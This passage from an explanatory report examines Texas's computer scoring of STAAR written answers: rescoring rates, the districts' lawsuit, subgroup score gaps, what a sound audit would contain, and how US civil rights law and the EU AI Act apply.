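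| Share of submitted responses first scored by computer | Computer scores raised | Human scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16% | 35% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 50% | 24% | 17% |

Some scores would rise on rescoring even if nothing had gone wrong the first time. In spring 2024, two human raters gave the same score to about 76% of two-point short answers. If the second rater is as likely to score higher as lower, rescoring would raise about 12% of such answers. The agency never lowers a score after a review, so no reductions offset these increases. Districts also have good reason to submit surprisingly low scores for review, and these are more likely than others to be too low by chance.

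About 28% of rescoring requests in 2025 led to a higher score, compared with 21% in 2026. The drop may mean that districts had already been submitting their most doubtful scores, or that scoring improved. According to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), scores changed for less than 0.5% of all open-ended reading responses in 2026. This figure doesn't measure the error rate, because nobody reviewed most of the other responses.

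Third-grade results from 2025 are harder to explain by ordinary disagreement. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that 85% of the roughly 450 third-grade tests Dallas submitted received higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted. A year earlier, the engine and human raters had differed by more than one point on only about 7% of third-grade essays, for ideas and for conventions alike. Something may have gone wrong with the 2025 question, the engine or the original human scoring, but a selected set of tests can't show which, or how many other pupils were affected.

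A separate review in September 2026 gave extra credit to about 27,200 pupils for "text entry" answers, in which they type a number, word or phrase. *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that the engine had scored none of these answers. The review is therefore not evidence about the engine.

### The districts' complaint and the state's defence

School districts sued the state's education commissioner in 2024. Their *Amended Petition for Declaratory Judgment and Application for Temporary Injunctive Relief* (2024) argued that the commissioner had introduced computer scoring without ensuring that scores remained valid and reliable. The districts had seen a sharp rise in zero scores on essays. According to the teachers' union Texas AFT, about 8 in 10 written responses on the English II test received a zero in the first autumn of automated scoring,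 compared with about a quarter the previous spring, when people scored every response.

The districts also object to the consequences of scoring errors. STAAR results help determine each school's A–F rating, and repeated low ratings can lead to a state takeover. The superintendent of Alpine, a small district in West Texas, complained that the rating system makes no allowance for error in the scores. At one Dallas high school, rescoring changed seven pupils' results from fail to pass, but for weeks before that they might have expected to take remedial English.

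The state replies that more zeros are to be expected in autumn because many pupils who sit that test have already failed it once. The spring 2024 data partly support this. On the English II essay, people gave a zero for ideas to 23% of the randomly sampled essays, and the engine gave a zero to 21%. The engine also gave slightly fewer zeros than people in every other grade. But the questions and the engine's training were different in autumn 2023, so the spring data don't settle what happened then. Having people rescore a random sample of the autumn essays would have shown whether the extra zeros came from weaker pupils, harsher scoring or both.

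The agency also points out that it studied the method on spring 2023 responses before adopting it, and that rescoring changes scores given by people too. Scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost an extra $15–20 million a year and delay results. Avoiding this is a real benefit, but a lower cost doesn't make a wrong score more acceptable to the pupil who receives it.

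In July 2025, Texas's Fifteenth Court of Appeals ruled for the state in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District*. The court relied partly on testimony from Andrew Ho, a Harvard testing specialist who advises Texas on its tests, that the evidence pointed to a real decline in achievement. It also reasoned that rescoring shows whether a machine and a person agree, but not which of them is right. That is true for a single essay, but with several independent ratings of a random sample of essays, researchers can estimate how far the machine and human scores are from the true score.

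Rescoring on request also creates a fairness problem. The agency charges $50 when a score doesn't change, so Dallas's 5,420 requests in 2025 could have cost the district about $176,000. The principal of the Dallas high school, where most pupils come from low-income families, thought parents were unlikely to risk the fee. Two pupils with the same undeserved score may therefore end up with different results because only one has a district willing to pay.

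Since December 2025, human scorers in Texas have automatically rescored essays on the reading tests when a pupil is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). The agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* explains that a 2025 state law, House Bill 8, requires this rescoring from the 2027–28 school year and that the agency chose to start early. The rule treats all pupils alike, but it can miss large scoring errors. A pupil who wrongly lost 4 points on an essay may be well below the next level because of that error, and so never get the automatic review.

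### Results by group in Texas

Texas has published a report on spring 2024 that compares engine and human scores in the random sample for girls and boys, Black, Latino and white pupils, pupils from low-income families, and "emergent bilingual" pupils, the state's term for English learners. The report subtracts engine scores from human scores, but the table reverses the sign, so a positive standardised mean difference (SMD) means that the engine gave higher scores on average.

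| Score | White | Black | Latino | Emergent bilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-point answers | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Two-point answers | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Essays, ideas | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Essays, conventions | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.01 |

These averages give no sign that the engine marked Black, Latino or emergent bilingual pupils down relative to human raters, but the differences on single questions were larger. On the third-grade essay, the engine's scores for conventions were lower than human raters' by 0.15 for white pupils and 0.08 for emergent bilingual pupils. On the seventh-grade essay, its scores were higher by 0.05 for white pupils and 0.10 for emergent bilingual pupils. At least three of the 24 questions would have failed the 2012 limit of 0.10 for some group, though all met the state's looser limit.

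Compared with human scores, the engine's conventions scores were more favourable to emergent bilingual pupils than to white pupils in every grade from 3 to 9. If emergent bilingual pupils write lower-scoring essays on average, ordinary noise in the engine would produce this pattern by pulling both groups' scores towards the middle.

On one tenth-grade reading question, however, the engine matched the human score on only 77.8% of emergent bilingual pupils' answers, while two human scorers agreed on 83.6%. This did not meet the state's limit for agreement. The engine also failed to meet the limit for boys, so the problem was probably not specific to emergent bilingual pupils.

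The larger gap in the evidence is that the report doesn't show how often each group of pupils received an automatic zero, which no person reviews. The engine gives a zero to any essay that is blank, has fewer than nine words, mostly copies the passage or question, or is mainly in Spanish. In spring 2024, about 10% of all essays and about 16% of third-grade essays received one. Most of these essays probably deserved a zero, but the comparison by group excludes them, and pupils who are still learning English may be more likely to rely on the passage's wording or switch to Spanish.

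The state also uses the engine for parts of TELPAS, its English proficiency test for English learners, and The Texas Tribune reports that this has drawn similar criticism. Because everyone who takes TELPAS is an English learner, a useful check would compare them by first language.

### What a sound audit contains

An audit should start from a random sample, because responses chosen by districts or by the engine's own confidence can't represent the rest. Two people should score each sampled response without seeing the machine's score. Auditors can then estimate rating error from the disagreements between the two scorers, and so compare pupils with equal true scores. Texas already collects much of this data.

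| What an audit needs | Texas, spring 2024 |
|---|---|
| Random sample with independent human scores | About 10% of responses |
| Two human scores per response | All sampled essays and about a quarter of short answers |
| Responses not used in training | Only partly: the sample overlaps with the retraining data |
| Results by group | Sex, three racial groups, family income and emergent bilingual status |
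| Margins of error | Not given |
| Comparison at equal true scores | Not given |
| Automatic zeros by group | Not given |
| Repeated for each new model | Reports listed for spring 2023 and spring 2024 |

The overlap with the training data probably did little harm, since the engine's scores agreed with human scores about as well on responses kept out of training. But two raters had agreed on most of the responses used for retraining, so the held-out responses were easier to score than usual.

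The missing margins of error matter less for Texas than they would for a small test. The smallest group reported has about 4,000 essays, which gives its SMD a margin of roughly ±0.02. The missing margins matter much more for groups that the report leaves out. Pupils who were not Black, Latino or white, including Asian pupils, wrote about one response in nine.

A flat 10% sample gives imprecise estimates for small groups. If 1,000 pupils speak Vietnamese at home, the sample includes only 100 of them, and the margin for their SMD is about ±0.10. Having people score all 1,000 would cut the margin to about ±0.03. An audit can sample small groups more heavily and then weight the results so that the overall figures still represent all pupils.

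Auditors also need to allow for the number of comparisons. The Texas report has 32 sets of scores and seven groups, or 224 comparisons. Even if the engine matched the raters perfectly on average, about 11 would appear significant by chance at the usual 5% level. A better test is to look for a gap that recurs across questions, then check whether it appears in new responses.

The spring 2024 results don't show how the engine performed in later years, because the questions change and developers train new models for them. As of July 2026, the Texas Education Agency's *Technical Digest* page listed no study of the engine after spring 2024, and so none covering the disputed third-grade essay of 2025. The agency says it compares the engine's scores with human scores throughout each testing period, and pauses scoring and reprograms the engine if they don't match closely enough. If the agency published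 those comparisons by group, outsiders could check them.

If the raters and the engine share a penalty, even a perfect sample would not reveal it. The spring 2024 report includes no test for a shared penalty, such as a comparison of human scores for original and corrected versions of the same answers.

Other test makers vary in what they disclose. ETS published the large gaps for test takers in mainland China that led it to limit e-rater's role in the GRE. LanguageCert left group-level effects to later phases of its validation work. Duolingo's guide for teachers gives an overall agreement rate. Texas's report, though incomplete, is more informative than a single agreement rate.

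Cambium both built the Texas engine and evaluated it. A bill introduced in 2025 proposed that an independent body certify that a scoring method showed no "measurable bias" against certain groups of pupils (LegiPlex, 2025). Independent certification is sensible, but the standard is unworkable. In a sample as large as Texas's, even a trivial difference is measurable, while a small test could pass because it had too few pupils to reveal bias. A better rule would set the largest acceptable gap and require the whole margin of error around the measured gap to fall within that limit.

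House Bill 8 replaces STAAR with a new set of tests from 2027–28. Under the version described in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), advisory committees or a body independent of the agency and the test's developer must find a new test valid and reliable before pupils take it. Their review could include an audit of the scoring engine, but the requirement as described doesn't mention results by group.

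### Professional standards and US civil rights law

When test takers write or speak their own answers, Standard 3.8 of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* makes test developers and users responsible for collecting and reporting evidence that the scores can be validly interpreted for relevant subgroups. An overall agreement rate doesn't meet this requirement. But the *Standards* set no maximum gap between subgroups and no schedule for repeating the analysis, so two programmes can both claim to follow them while doing very different amounts of work.

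The Standards are not law, but US federal law requires states' school accountability tests to be consistent with recognised professional testing standards. The federal education department reviews the states' evidence for this. There is no equivalent review of private admissions and language tests.

Civil rights law applies more widely. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include state school systems and most universities. Deliberately scoring one racial group more harshly would clearly break it. A biased engine is more likely to raise a claim of disparate impact, in which a rule that applies to everyone harms one group disproportionately. Such a claim usually turns on three questions:

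1. Does the practice harm the group substantially more than others?
2. Is it necessary for a legitimate educational purpose?
3. Would another practice serve that purpose about as well with less harm?

A federal court applied this analysis to an earlier Texas test in *GI Forum v. Texas Education Agency* (2000). The court accepted that the state's graduation test had a disproportionate effect on Black and Hispanic pupils, but upheld it as educationally necessary. The plaintiffs had not shown an equally effective alternative. In a case about a scoring engine, comparing its scores with human scores by group would bear directly on the third question. If the engine widened a gap between groups and fair human scoring did not, human scoring or a better engine would be an obvious alternative, though the state could argue that it cost too much.

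Researchers at the New Jersey Institute of Technology reportedly examined which first-year students were sent to remedial writing classes based on the machine-scored essay in ACCUPLACER, a College Board test that colleges use to place new students in courses. They concluded that the scores worked against some groups and could expose the institute to a claim under Title VI, and the institute stopped using them for placement. A college can find a problem in its own placement data that a test maker's overall figures don't reveal. But without human scores for the same essays, the college can't tell whether the engine, the question or earlier schooling caused the unequal placement.

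Disparate-impact claims have become harder to bring. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI, which left enforcement to federal agencies. An executive order in April 2025 directed those agencies to give such cases low priority, and that December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI rules. Pupils can still sue over intentional discrimination. The Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974 also protects English learners by requiring schools to take appropriate action to overcome language barriers.

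### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they determine admission to education or are intended to evaluate learning outcomes. The Act can apply to a company outside the EU if people use its system's output in the EU, so it could cover an American engine whose scores a university in the EU relies on.

Several of the Act's duties match parts of a sound audit. Providers must examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Their instructions to users must, where appropriate, describe how the system performs for specific groups. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and they must monitor it once it is in use. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, although people may dispute whether retraining an engine on this year's essays counts as substantial.

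The Act is weaker on independence and openness. Providers of educational systems assess their own compliance, and information about group performance goes to the organisation using the system, not necessarily to the public or test takers. The Act also makes an exception for some systems that only detect deviations in decisions people have already made. A machine score used only to check human raters might qualify, but one that counts towards the result would not.

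These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but during 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. As of December 2026, makers of scoring engines still have a year to prepare. Systems already on the market by the new date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though those that public authorities use must comply by a later deadline.
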